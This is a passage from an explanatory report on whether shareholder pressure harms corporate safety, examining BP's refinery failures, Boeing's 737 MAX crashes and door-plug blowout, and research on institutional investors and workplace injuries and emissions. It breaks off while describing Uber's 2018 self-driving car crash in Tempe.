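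The managers who ran the Texas City refinery had much shorter horizons than a long-term shareholder. The refinery had nine managers in about eight years before the explosion, including five between 2001 and 2003. Consultants who surveyed the workforce shortly before the explosion reported that managers found it easier to put off repairs because the consequences might come after they had left. An owner who expects to sell before the benefit of a repair arrives has the same incentive, but here it arose from how BP moved its managers around, and would have existed even if BP's shareholders had planned to hold their shares for decades.

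Stein's model also fits, since outsiders could not see how much training or maintenance the refinery had cut. But a company that never thought about its share price might have made the same cuts to be more efficient. Shavell's argument does not fit BP well, because BP was rich enough to pay for the harm from either accident.

Jensen's supporters could see BP as a case where scattered shareholders failed to watch their managers. No member of BP's board was responsible for checking how well the company prevented major accidents. A fund that controlled the company might have asked harder questions about the leaks. But it might also have admired the refinery's falling costs and record profit, as BP's executives did.

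### Other refineries and oil companies

Pressure from the stock market isn't enough on its own to cause such accidents. BP's refineries all had the same shareholders, but some were more dangerous than others. The Baker panel found problems at all five but described a very open and trusting culture at Cherry Point, in Washington state, and a poor one at Texas City. The manager who refused to make the full 25% cut also worked for these shareholders.

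Other large oil companies were also publicly listed, and some had disasters too. The Exxon Valdez tanker had caused the largest oil spill in US waters before Macondo, and an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people in 1989. Bailey's *A chain of mistakes* reports that the National Commission thought the failures at Macondo cast doubt on the whole industry's safety culture. However, contractors told the consultants at Texas City that the refinery had many hazards they would not find at other plants in the area. Both could be true if the whole industry had a safety problem and BP's was worse.

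Measuring how much worse BP was would require counts of leaks and fires per refinery at companies with different owners. A list of disasters isn't enough, because it leaves out how many plants each company ran and for how long. The Baker panel made no findings about other companies, and when it reported in 2007, the industry had not agreed on a common measure of process safety. The panel recommended that BP help develop one.

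## Boeing: the 737 MAX and the door plug

Boeing, like BP, was a large listed company that could afford to prevent its accidents. Critics blame its shareholders more directly than BP's, because Boeing paid them tens of billions of dollars while it developed and sold the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of another in flight.

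### The software behind the crashes

The 737 MAX is an update of an airliner from the 1960s. Its engines are larger than the previous model's and sit in a different position, which makes the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

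The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used the reading from only one. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The plane crashed 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a bad reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

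The most detailed account of Boeing's decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The contracts and emails quoted in the House report are therefore more reliable than its conclusions about Boeing's culture.

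Pilots could stop MCAS if they knew what was happening. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the moving part of the tail. The captain left this out of the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know.

Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version, and within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing's chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, later told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

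Boeing expected pilots to recognise a malfunction quickly, and federal guidance assumes they will respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic." Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents. The rules did not require it to tell the FAA or airlines, and the committee found no evidence that it did.

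### The cost of simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1m per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200m and $391m.

This goal affected how Boeing described MCAS. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact," so employees planned to call it an addition to an existing system. The same year, an engineer suggested a computerised check on airspeed readings, like the one the larger 787 already had. Managers turned it down because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

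These documents are better evidence of a commercial motive than investigators found for BP's Macondo well, because they record the reasons for some decisions. They are less clear about why MCAS relied on one sensor. A Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS, but the company kept the design. The aircraft already had two sensors, so using both would have needed little extra hardware.

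Avoiding simulator training turned out to be a bad deal for shareholders. By early 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19bn. Avoiding the $391m Southwest discount would, on its own, have been worthwhile only if it raised the chance of such a loss by less than about 2 percentage points. The total saving was larger, because other airlines presumably valued cheaper training too. But Boeing's managers may never have thought they were taking this gamble. Boeing later said it had relied on standard industry assumptions about pilots' reactions, and anyone who trusted those assumptions would have seen little safety benefit in more training.

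The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also documents pressure to finish on time. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012, Boeing cut testing of the aircraft's electronics by 2,000 hours to save money. It later gave the chief project engineer company stock for keeping to the schedule, much as BP tied half of its bonuses to costs.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, warned the programme's general manager that rushed production was harming quality. When they met, Pierson told him that the military would stop production over such problems. According to Pierson, the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production. The committee attributes the crashes mainly to the design, so Pierson's warning is more relevant to the door plug, which came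 loose from an aircraft that Boeing finished at the same factory.

### Payments to shareholders

A company can pay its shareholders a dividend or buy back some of their shares. A buyback spreads profit over fewer shares, so profit per share rises. Boeing (2019) reported buying back 26.1 million shares, roughly 4% of the total, for $9.0bn in 2018.

The economist William Lazonick, whom the House committee cites, counted $43.1bn of buybacks and $17.4bn of dividends between 2013 and 2019. His article appeared in May 2019, so his figures can't cover all of that year. He argued that these payments may have left too little money for testing and safety analysis. The table gives figures from Boeing (2020) for the last two years of this period.

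| $bn | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations, after research and development | 15.3 | −2.4 |
| Research and development | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Buildings and equipment | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Share buybacks | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| Dividends | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Debt at the end of the year | 13.8 | 27.3 |

In 2018 Boeing had $13.6bn left after paying for research, buildings and equipment. It paid 95% of that to shareholders, about four times what it spent on research and development. According to its annual report for 2016, Boeing spent $7bn on buybacks that year and generated $10.5bn of cash from operations, a company record at the time.

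These figures show that Boeing had money to spare, so it is hard to argue that buybacks left the MAX short of funds. An industry analyst estimated in 2011 that a completely new aircraft would cost about $10bn and new engines for the old one about $3bn. The $60.5bn that Lazonick reports is more than eight times the $7bn difference.

The timing also counts against the claim. Boeing chose to update the 737 in 2011 and cut the testing hours in 2012, both before Lazonick's count of buybacks starts in 2013. Research spending also did not rise when buybacks fell by more than $6bn in 2019, although this is a weak test because the grounding of the MAX was using up cash.

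A more plausible argument is that the desire for a higher share price led Boeing both to buy back shares and to keep costs down. The committee describes how Boeing merged with a rival, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997 and moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas to be Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant Boeing to be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm." Current and former employees told the committee that schedules and costs had come to matter more than engineering. But employees who contact an investigation are likely to be unhappier than most, and the committee attributes the share-price argument to critics.

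Boeing's share price rose from $58 at the time of the merger to $383 shortly before the Lion Air crash, and to $440 by 1 March 2019, four months after the crash. Investors apparently did not think the crash revealed a serious flaw in Boeing's best-selling aircraft. Managers who watched the share price would have had little reason to rethink MCAS before the second crash. This fits Stein's model, since investors couldn't see how the software worked or what testing Boeing had skipped.

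Shavell's argument that firms take too little care when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause doesn't fit Boeing. At $383 a share, the company was worth over $200bn, so its shareholders had far more to lose than the crashes eventually cost them.

Buybacks could still make a company less safe later by using up money it will need in a crisis. Boeing's debt doubled in 2019, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rose at companies short of cash. A cash shortage can't explain the two crashes, which happened before the debt rose, but it could have affected the factory in later years.

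### Competition from Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing at first played down the threat. In January 2011 the head of its airliner business told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737 and that a new small aircraft might come out towards the end of the decade.

That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing dropped its plan for a new aircraft and offered a 737 with new engines instead. American split its order between the two manufacturers in July, and Boeing formally launched the MAX in August.

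Competition therefore explains the hurry well, and a family or pension fund that owned Boeing would have faced the same threat. A more patient owner might have accepted losing some orders while Boeing developed a new aircraft. But the 787 would have worried any owner, because its production losses had passed $26bn by January 2015, on top of its development costs.

A new design might not have been safer than the MAX. Regulators grounded the 787, which was a new design, in 2013 after two battery fires. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had made flawed assumptions about the batteries' safety and that the FAA had supervised the company poorly. The House committee found much the same problems with the MAX.

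### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf that aircraft meet its rules. Boeing received this authority in its current form in 2009, according to Aviation News Online's *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*. The arrangement means the FAA doesn't need to employ an expert on every part of an aircraft, but Boeing still controls these employees' pay and careers.

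In a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. At least four representatives knew about the test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 another representative raised concerns about MCAS acting repeatedly and about faulty sensor readings, both of which were central to the two crashes. Colleagues dismissed these concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

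Nuclear plants have a stronger arrangement, because the regulator employs the inspectors who work at each plant. At Boeing, delegation helps explain why the FAA missed the danger, but not why Boeing's employees wanted to play down MCAS. The problem also went beyond delegation. When FAA staff first examined MCAS in detail, in a draft review between the two crashes, they still concluded that Boeing had followed the rules.

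After the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and not to activate repeatedly. In January 2020 it recommended simulator training for MAX pilots, which it had spent years trying to avoid. It also created a safety committee on its board and had engineers across the company report to the chief engineer.

### The missing bolts

Minutes after an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 left Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the plane. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and the pilots landed safely.

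The previous September, workers had replaced damaged rivets near the plug at Boeing's Renton factory. The four bolts that held the plug in place were removed during the repair and never put back. WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols* reports that a single bolt would have prevented the blowout, and that investigators never found out who closed the plug. Manufacturing Dive explains that the plug moved gradually upward over many flights until it came out.

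Boeing's procedures allowed only certain technicians to open or close a door plug, but according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, none of them was working when somebody closed this one. Nobody properly documented the work, so the quality inspection that should have caught the missing bolts never took place.

In its final report in July 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately. AVweb's *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door Plug Final Report* reports that the NTSB also criticised the FAA's inspections and audits. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said such an accident happens only with "multiple system failures" (OPB, 2025).

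A shortage of experienced staff may be part of the explanation. Good Morning America reported that only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team had been trained to remove a plug and had done it before. Boeing had also rehired retired workers in 2018 to keep production moving at Renton. Neither fact shows that the factory once had more people who could remove a plug, a job that may always have been rare.

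Before the crashes, engineers had noticed several of the problems with MCAS, but the people with authority to change the design either didn't hear the engineers' concerns or didn't act on them. Lost experience is therefore a poor explanation for the crashes.

### Boeing's safety culture in 2024

Seven weeks after the blowout, an expert panel that Congress had ordered in 2020 published its review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of documents, but its job did not include investigating particular accidents, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. Its evidence is useful partly because the panel did not start from an accident and look for someone to blame.

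Koenig (2024) reports that the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees. Employees who checked aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation, and training and procedures changed so often that workers were confused. The bolts went missing in a factory with these problems, although the panel's findings can't show that confusion caused that mistake.

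Five years after the second crash, Boeing had reorganised the unit that checks its aircraft for the FAA, which left managers with fewer opportunities to punish the unit's members. But Boeing still paid those members, and managers could still punish them through their pay and through the rankings that decide who goes on unpaid leave, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024).

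In an update to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. By June 2025 Homendy thought Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had made many improvements but had more to do. Boeing and its supplier were redesigning the plug to stay in place without the bolts, though they did not expect approval before 2026.

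### Spirit AeroSystems

That supplier was Spirit AeroSystems, which made the plug and first installed it. Spirit was part of Boeing until 2005, when Boeing sold it to the private equity firm Onex. It later became a listed company, and Boeing has since bought it back.

Hart and colleagues' model of contractors helps explain how such a sale could reduce quality. Suppose Boeing pays a supplier a fixed price for each fuselage, the body of the aircraft. The supplier saves $50,000 by rushing the riveting, and Boeing then spends $200,000 on delays and repairs. A single company that made the fuselage and assembled the aircraft would lose $150,000 by rushing, so it would have no reason to do so. Boeing can reduce the problem by inspecting fuselages and charging the supplier for defects, but it can charge only for the defects it finds.

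The door plug accident only partly fits this account. Spirit's employees replaced the damaged rivets at Renton, so work on a supplier's part was delaying production at Boeing's factory. But the NTSB mainly blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its own workers. Even if Boeing had never sold Spirit, its workers could have failed to reinstall the bolts after any repair that required opening the plug.

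The case provides even less evidence about private equity, because Spirit was a listed company when the bolts went missing. To blame Onex, researchers would need a difference-in-differences study comparing changes in defects at Spirit with changes at similar suppliers.

### Finding a comparison

No aircraft maker is a good comparison for Boeing. A good one would differ only in its owners, or in how much it paid them, and would otherwise share Boeing's circumstances: an ageing best-seller, a rival that had just launched a more efficient model, and a regulator that delegated as much as the FAA. Airbus is the closest, but it is also listed, has governments among its largest shareholders and answers mainly to a different regulator. It launched its new model first, so it did not have to rush to catch up.

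Comparing Boeing before and after the 1997 merger would keep the company the same, but competition and the FAA's delegation system also changed. Suppliers would be better to study because there are many of them, with different kinds of owner. Researchers could count the defects Boeing finds in each supplier's parts before and after a change of owner. Boeing's purchase of Spirit allows this comparison, but Boeing was also tightening its quality checks at the time, which could reveal more defects at first even if the work was improving. Counting defects would also miss dangers like MCAS, because the factory installed the software just as Boeing designed it.

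## Long-term institutional shareholders

Critics of Boeing blame shareholders who wanted their money quickly. If the critics are right, companies with more patient shareholders should be safer. Most shares in large American companies belong to institutional investors, organisations such as pension funds, mutual funds and index funds that hold shares for other people. *Institutional ownership and non-financial misconduct* (Li and Raghunandan, 2019) reports that institutions held 66.4% of the average company's shares in 2004 and 78.4% in 2015. Some institutions keep a share for decades and others for weeks.

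### Measuring how long investors hold

Researchers rarely know how long an institution means to keep its shares, so they infer it from how fast it trades. Large American institutions must report their holdings to the SEC every quarter. The usual measure, the churn ratio, compares two of these reports:

churn = Σ |N₁ − N₀| P₁ / [½ Σ (N₁P₁ + N₀P₀)]

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of shares in a company that the institution held at the start and end of the quarter, P₀ and P₁ are the share prices at those times, and Σ is the sum over all companies in the portfolio. The numerator is the value of the shares the institution bought and sold, and the denominator is the average value of its portfolio.

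Suppose a fund owns 1m shares in each of two companies, all priced at $50. Over a quarter, the first company's price rises to $60. The fund sells 200,000 of its shares in that company for $12m and spends the money on 240,000 shares in the second, still at $50. It has traded $24m of shares and its portfolio has grown from $100m to $110m, so its churn is $24m divided by the average portfolio value of $105m, or about 23%. Churn counts both the sale and the purchase it paid for, so the fund replaced about 11% of its portfolio. At that quarterly pace, it would keep an average share for a little over two years.

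Li and Raghunandan average each institution's churn over four quarters and classify the institution as long-term if its average is below the median. This classification is relative to other institutions and doesn't require holding shares for any particular number of years. Churn also covers the whole portfolio, so a fund that trades quickly overall could still have owned one company for a decade.

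In 1998 the accounting researcher Brian Bushee grouped institutional investors using additional information, including how widely each one spreads its money. Transient investors trade quickly and own small stakes in many companies. Dedicated investors keep large stakes in a few companies for a long time. Quasi-indexers trade little and own small stakes in a great many companies, as an index fund does. Bushee found that managers were more likely to cut research spending to avoid reporting a fall in profit when transient investors owned a very large share of the company. Stein's model predicts this behaviour, but Bushee studied research spending rather than safety spending.

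### Pressing managers or selling shares

A shareholder who dislikes how a company operates can sell the shares, or keep them and press the managers to change. Selling hurts the managers only if it lowers the share price, which it will barely do if other investors are happy to buy. *Divestment and Engagement* (Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu, 2024) reports that CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees, made this argument against a bill that would have forced it to sell its fossil fuel shares. The paper also cites a model by Edmans and colleagues (2023), in which an investor who refuses to own any polluter gives polluters no reason to make small improvements.

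Index funds can't threaten to sell a company's shares, because they have to hold them for as long as the company stays in the index. They can still vote and talk to managers. In 2017 BlackRock, Exxon's largest shareholder, voted against two of the company's directors over a policy that stopped directors from discussing climate change with shareholders. Exxon then let its directors meet shareholders to discuss the subject.

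Li and Raghunandan counted 1,446 shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters, and only 12 won a majority. But sponsors withdrew proposals more often at companies with more institutional ownership, possibly because managers had already agreed to take some action.

An institution that presses managers on safety bears the full cost but shares the benefit with other shareholders. Suppose it could spend $200,000 investigating a company's factories and prevent accidents that would cost shareholders $2m. The investigation would be worth its cost to an institution with a 15% stake, which would gain $300,000, but not to one with a 5% stake, which would gain $100,000. A firm that manages index funds has even less reason to investigate, because the gain belongs to its clients and the firm earns only a small fee on it.

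Defenders of index funds reply that the funds can make some demands of every company at once with little effort, such as asking them all to publish their emissions. That defence is weaker for safety, because a problem like the faulty level gauge at the Texas City refinery could be discovered only by investigating that refinery.

### Injuries and shareholders' attention

*Institutional investors and workplace safety* (Chung, Choi and Pham, 2025) finds that companies with more institutional ownership invest more in safety and have lower injury and illness rates. The link with injury and illness rates is especially strong where dedicated investors are near the company's workplaces and where many workers belong to unions. Nearby investors may hear about a dangerous factory sooner, but they may also know which local companies are well run and buy shares in those.

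Chung and colleagues use injury records from OSHA. In *Leading safely*, Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues (2025) explain that data from OSHA's yearly survey of about 80,000 workplaces are comparable only from 2002 to 2011. OSHA changed its reporting rules in 2002 and lost the survey's funding in 2012. Studies that rely on these data therefore miss most of the recent growth of index funds.

Chowdhury, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional shareholder distraction and workplace safety*, came closer to an experiment by looking for times when shareholders were busy with something else. Suppose two institutions matter equally to a trucking company. The first has 40% of its portfolio in drug companies and the second has none. If drug company shares soar or crash in one quarter, the first institution's staff will spend more time on those holdings and less on the trucking company. A simple distraction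 score for the trucking company would be half of 40%, or 0.2, that quarter, and zero in a quarter when nothing unusual happens in other industries.

The trucking company keeps the same shareholders, and events in the drug industry shouldn't affect how it loads its trucks. If injuries rise with the distraction score, the shareholders' choice of company is therefore unlikely to be the reason. Chowdhury and colleagues found that injury rates were about 11% higher when distraction was one standard deviation higher. The increase was larger at companies with weak governance and at those that outsiders found hard to assess. The researchers conclude that managers became more short-sighted when fewer people were watching them.

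The method fails if the other industry affects the company other than by distracting its shareholders. Investors often prefer local companies, so a Texas manufacturer may have shareholders who own a lot of oil shares. An oil boom could distract those shareholders and also draw experienced workers away from the factory. The size of the effect is also a little surprising, because it is about as large as the fall in injuries after private equity bought listed companies, although here the companies were not bought and their shareholders were only distracted.

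A doctoral thesis by Zhang (2025) also links distracted shareholders to more injuries, again especially at companies with weak governance. Both results suggest that attention from institutions protects workers on balance, which is closer to Jensen's view than to the idea that investors' scrutiny makes managers cut corners. But shareholders can be attentive without being patient, and vice versa, so these results are only weak evidence about the effects of patience.

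### Federal penalties

Li and Raghunandan used the Violation Tracker database to study penalties that 47 federal agencies imposed between 2004 and 2015. More than a third of the database's entries are OSHA fines, and others concern unpaid wages or pollution. In any one year, about 26% of the companies in the study committed at least one violation that led to a penalty.

A company was less likely to commit such a violation in the year after institutions held more of its shares. The estimate implies that a company owned almost entirely by institutions is 3.9 percentage points less likely to commit one than a company where they own 35%, a difference of about 15% of the average rate. The method compares each company with itself over time. Long-term investors accounted for most of the effect. Their ownership was also associated with fewer environmental violations, although institutional ownership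 as a whole was not.

Fines are too small to explain on their own why institutions would care. The median company penalized in a given year paid about $48,000, or 0.001% of its sales. Li and Raghunandan suggest that investors worry about later lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. Rayfield and Unsal, in *Institutional monitoring and litigation risk*, found fewer employment lawsuits at companies with more institutional ownership, and long-term investors again had the larger effect.

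Once a company had committed a violation, institutional ownership made no difference to the size of its penalty. The violations may still have differed in seriousness, since agencies mostly set penalties by formula. In 2017, for example, an employer that broke minimum wage or overtime rules owed $1,925 for each underpaid worker, whether the shortfall was 10 cents an hour or a dollar.

The results come from a preliminary draft, and the sample includes only companies that were among the 2,500 largest at the end of 2015. Companies that had shrunk or collapsed by then are missing, and these may have cut safety the most. Penalties also depend on whether inspectors visit, so some of the difference could come from violations that nobody caught.

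### When large shareholders gain at workers' expense

Other evidence suggests that large shareholders can make workplaces less safe. Among 1,316 American companies, safety violations were more common when institutions with large stakes were located close to one another. Shareholders in the same city can coordinate more easily, so they may be better able to push managers towards efficiency at employees' expense.

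This can be true even if Chung and colleagues are right about nearby investors. They studied how close investors are to workplaces, and being closer should help investors learn about conditions there. Being close to other shareholders gives investors more power over managers but no extra information about the workplaces.

Falato and Kim found that workers lost out after large increases in concentrated institutional ownership. Shareholders' returns rose but productivity did not, which suggests that the shareholders' gains came mainly from the workers' losses. Those losses were larger when the shareholders were activists or dedicated investors. Dedicated investors are the patient kind that Chung and colleagues associate with fewer injuries.

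Unions may explain part of this conflict. The losses were worse in industries with weaker unions, while the link between institutional ownership and fewer injuries was stronger where unions were strong. Both patterns make sense if patient shareholders want profit as other shareholders do, and unions make injuries and pay cuts more expensive. In Caskey and Ozel's study of profit forecasts, injuries also rose less where unions were strong.

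### The three largest index managers

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which researchers call the Big Three, manage most of the world's index funds. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues, 2020) examines whether companies emitted less after the Big Three bought more of their shares. The journal version (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion.

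The three firms spoke directly with only a small share of the companies they owned. In its latest reporting year, BlackRock held calls or meetings with 1,458 companies, about 9% of its holdings. All three firms were more likely to contact companies with high emissions. Ormazabal and colleagues found that emissions did not predict which companies the firms contacted about non-environmental topics, so the firms were apparently not contacting high emitters just because they were large.

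Among companies in the MSCI World Index, which covers the largest listed companies in 24 developed countries, emissions were about 2% lower after the Big Three's combined stake rose by one standard deviation, or 2.1 percentage points. The link appeared only once their stake passed 3 or 4%, and it did not appear among smaller companies outside the index. It was much stronger in the later years of the 2005–2018 data, as each of the Big Three publicly committed to environmental goals.

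That timing fits the idea that the three firms were pressing companies to change, but they were most likely to contact large, heavy emitters, which also came under more pressure from governments and campaigners after the Paris climate agreement of 2015. Ormazabal and colleagues adjust for changes over time in each industry, country and size group, which deals with much of this problem. Some of the emissions figures are also the data vendor's model estimates for companies that didn't publish their own.

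### The Russell index method

Ormazabal and colleagues tried to get around these problems with a method that many studies of institutional investors use. Each year the index provider Russell ranks American companies by their market value at the end of May. The largest 1,000 go into the Russell 1000 and the next 2,000 into the Russell 2000. A small movement in share price can determine which index a company near the boundary joins.

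Which index a company belongs to matters because index funds buy each company in proportion to its share of the index. Suppose a company is worth $2bn, the companies in the Russell 1000 are together worth $20tn, and those in the Russell 2000 are together worth $2tn. The company would make up 0.01% of the Russell 1000 or 0.1% of the Russell 2000. If funds that track the Russell 1000 manage $100bn, they'll buy $10m of its shares, or 0.5% of the company. If funds that track the Russell 2000 manage $50bn, they'll buy $50m, or 2.5%. A slightly smaller company can therefore have five times as much of its stock in index funds.

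Because of the boundary, some companies gain index funds as shareholders almost at random. Ormazabal and colleagues found that emissions fell after companies gained Big Three shareholders in this way.

Kahn and colleagues object that the method only provides evidence about companies ranked near 1,000th. Exxon and other giant polluters rank far from that boundary, and investors have much more reason to pressure them. Li and Raghunandan could not use the method for most of their data, because Russell changed its rules in 2007 and earlier studies of this kind had stopped at 2006.

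A company that drops from the Russell 1000 to the Russell 2000 has usually just lost value compared with other companies. It may be selling less, and therefore producing and emitting less. Researchers therefore need to compare it with companies that lost a similar amount of value but did not switch indexes.

### Pension funds that want lower emissions

Kahn and colleagues used American public pension funds to separate what shareholders want from how many shares they own. They classed a fund as green if Democrats controlled its board or, in another version of the measure, held the state's governorship. Their data cover 29 funds and 5,241 industrial facilities belonging to 685 listed companies, from 2010 to 2021.

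Green funds might simply buy companies that are about to get cleaner. To deal with this, the researchers used two kinds of change that had nothing to do with the companies. One was an election that changed who controlled the fund, and the other came from funds' rules about how to divide their money. Suppose a fund has $100bn and must keep half of it in listed shares. If its property rises in value by $10bn, the fund is worth $110bn and needs $55bn of shares, so it buys another $5bn for reasons unrelated to the companies' emissions.

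When green pension funds' stake in a company rose by one percentage point, emissions at its plants fell by about 3% over the next four years. When other pension funds' stake rose, emissions stayed the same or increased. All these funds have pensions to pay decades from now, so a long horizon alone evidently did not lead a fund to push for lower emissions.

One percentage point is a big change for funds like these. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that CalPERS, the largest, owned $101bn of listed shares at the end of 2020, roughly a quarter of 1% of the American market. It is surprising that such small shareholders could have so much influence. The effect was larger for funds known for pressing managers, but green funds were no more hostile in their voting and brought no more proposals. Kahn and colleagues think persuasion mattered more than votes.

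The companies cut emissions mostly by producing less. At power plants, electricity output fell almost one-for-one with emissions, and the companies did not file more patents for green technology. If other companies' plants made up the missing electricity, total emissions fell by less than 3% of what these plants emitted, and perhaps hardly at all. But companies with green shareholders were no more likely to sell their dirtiest plants, so they weren't just passing the pollution to a new owner.

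### Ratings and real outcomes

Many studies of long-term shareholders use ratings of social responsibility instead of counting injuries or emissions. *Why do institutions like corporate social responsibility investments* (2019) found that companies do more socially responsible activities when investors with longer horizons own more of their shares. It used switches between the Russell indexes to deal with selection. The suggested reason is that a good reputation works like insurance against scandal. An investor who plans to hold for ten years will still own the shares if a scandal breaks in eight, while one who plans to hold for six months almost certainly won't.

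However, that result came mainly from what raters call strengths, such as charitable giving, and not from fewer concerns, such as fines. A company can add a strength without fixing anything dangerous. If a good reputation limits the harm an accident does to the company, that reputation could even reduce the company's incentive to prevent one.

Li and Raghunandan add that raters rely partly on what companies publish about themselves and use formulas that outsiders can't check. Penalties and injury counts have their own gaps, but a company can't improve them by writing a better annual report. Ratings are especially unhelpful for judging whether shareholders make companies safer, because an investor may buy shares in a company for its rating.

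### Changing companies or choosing them

Some investors clearly do choose companies that already have good records. Li and Raghunandan cite Starks, Venkat and Zhu (2018), who found that long-term investors prefer companies with good environmental and social ratings. Mutual funds that advertise themselves as socially responsible also seem mostly to choose such companies rather than change the ones they own. Heath and colleagues (2023) found that these funds' ownership had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on toxic releases, and the earlier version of the study by Kahn and colleagues reports the same result.

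Comparing each company with itself over time, as Li and Raghunandan do, helps only partly. Suppose a company hires a manager with a record of fixing dangerous factories. A long-term investor buys shares that year because of the hire, and violations fall the next year. The data would show ownership rising before violations fell, even though the investor did nothing to reduce them.

This objection applies less to index funds, because they don't pick companies. They held about four-fifths of the Big Three's average stake in the companies where emissions fell. The size of those stakes still depends on things that could matter, such as which indexes a company belongs to and which of those indexes savers are investing in, but not on a fund manager's view of the company's emissions. For injuries, the closest equivalent is the distraction study, where the shareholders stay the same and only their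 attention changes.

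## Self-driving cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Besides complaining or selling their shares, investors in a company that loses money can stop funding it. The company must then find another source of money or close. Developers of self-driving cars have worked under this threat for years. They had no profit to protect by cutting costs, so they were mainly under pressure to show progress.

Uber owned its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, while General Motors (GM) owned Cruise and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Waymo. Estimates of what Uber's unit cost vary widely. Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019) reports that Uber spent $457m in 2018 on research into self-driving cars, flying cars and other technology. Insiders told Business Insider that the self-driving unit alone was spending $600m a year, and others put it closer to $1bn.

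### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it did not use her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for such people and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

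The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take over. By the end of that second, the car could no longer stop in time. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

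### The safeguards Uber removed

Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the car drove itself, because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash and found that its system would have avoided 17 and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

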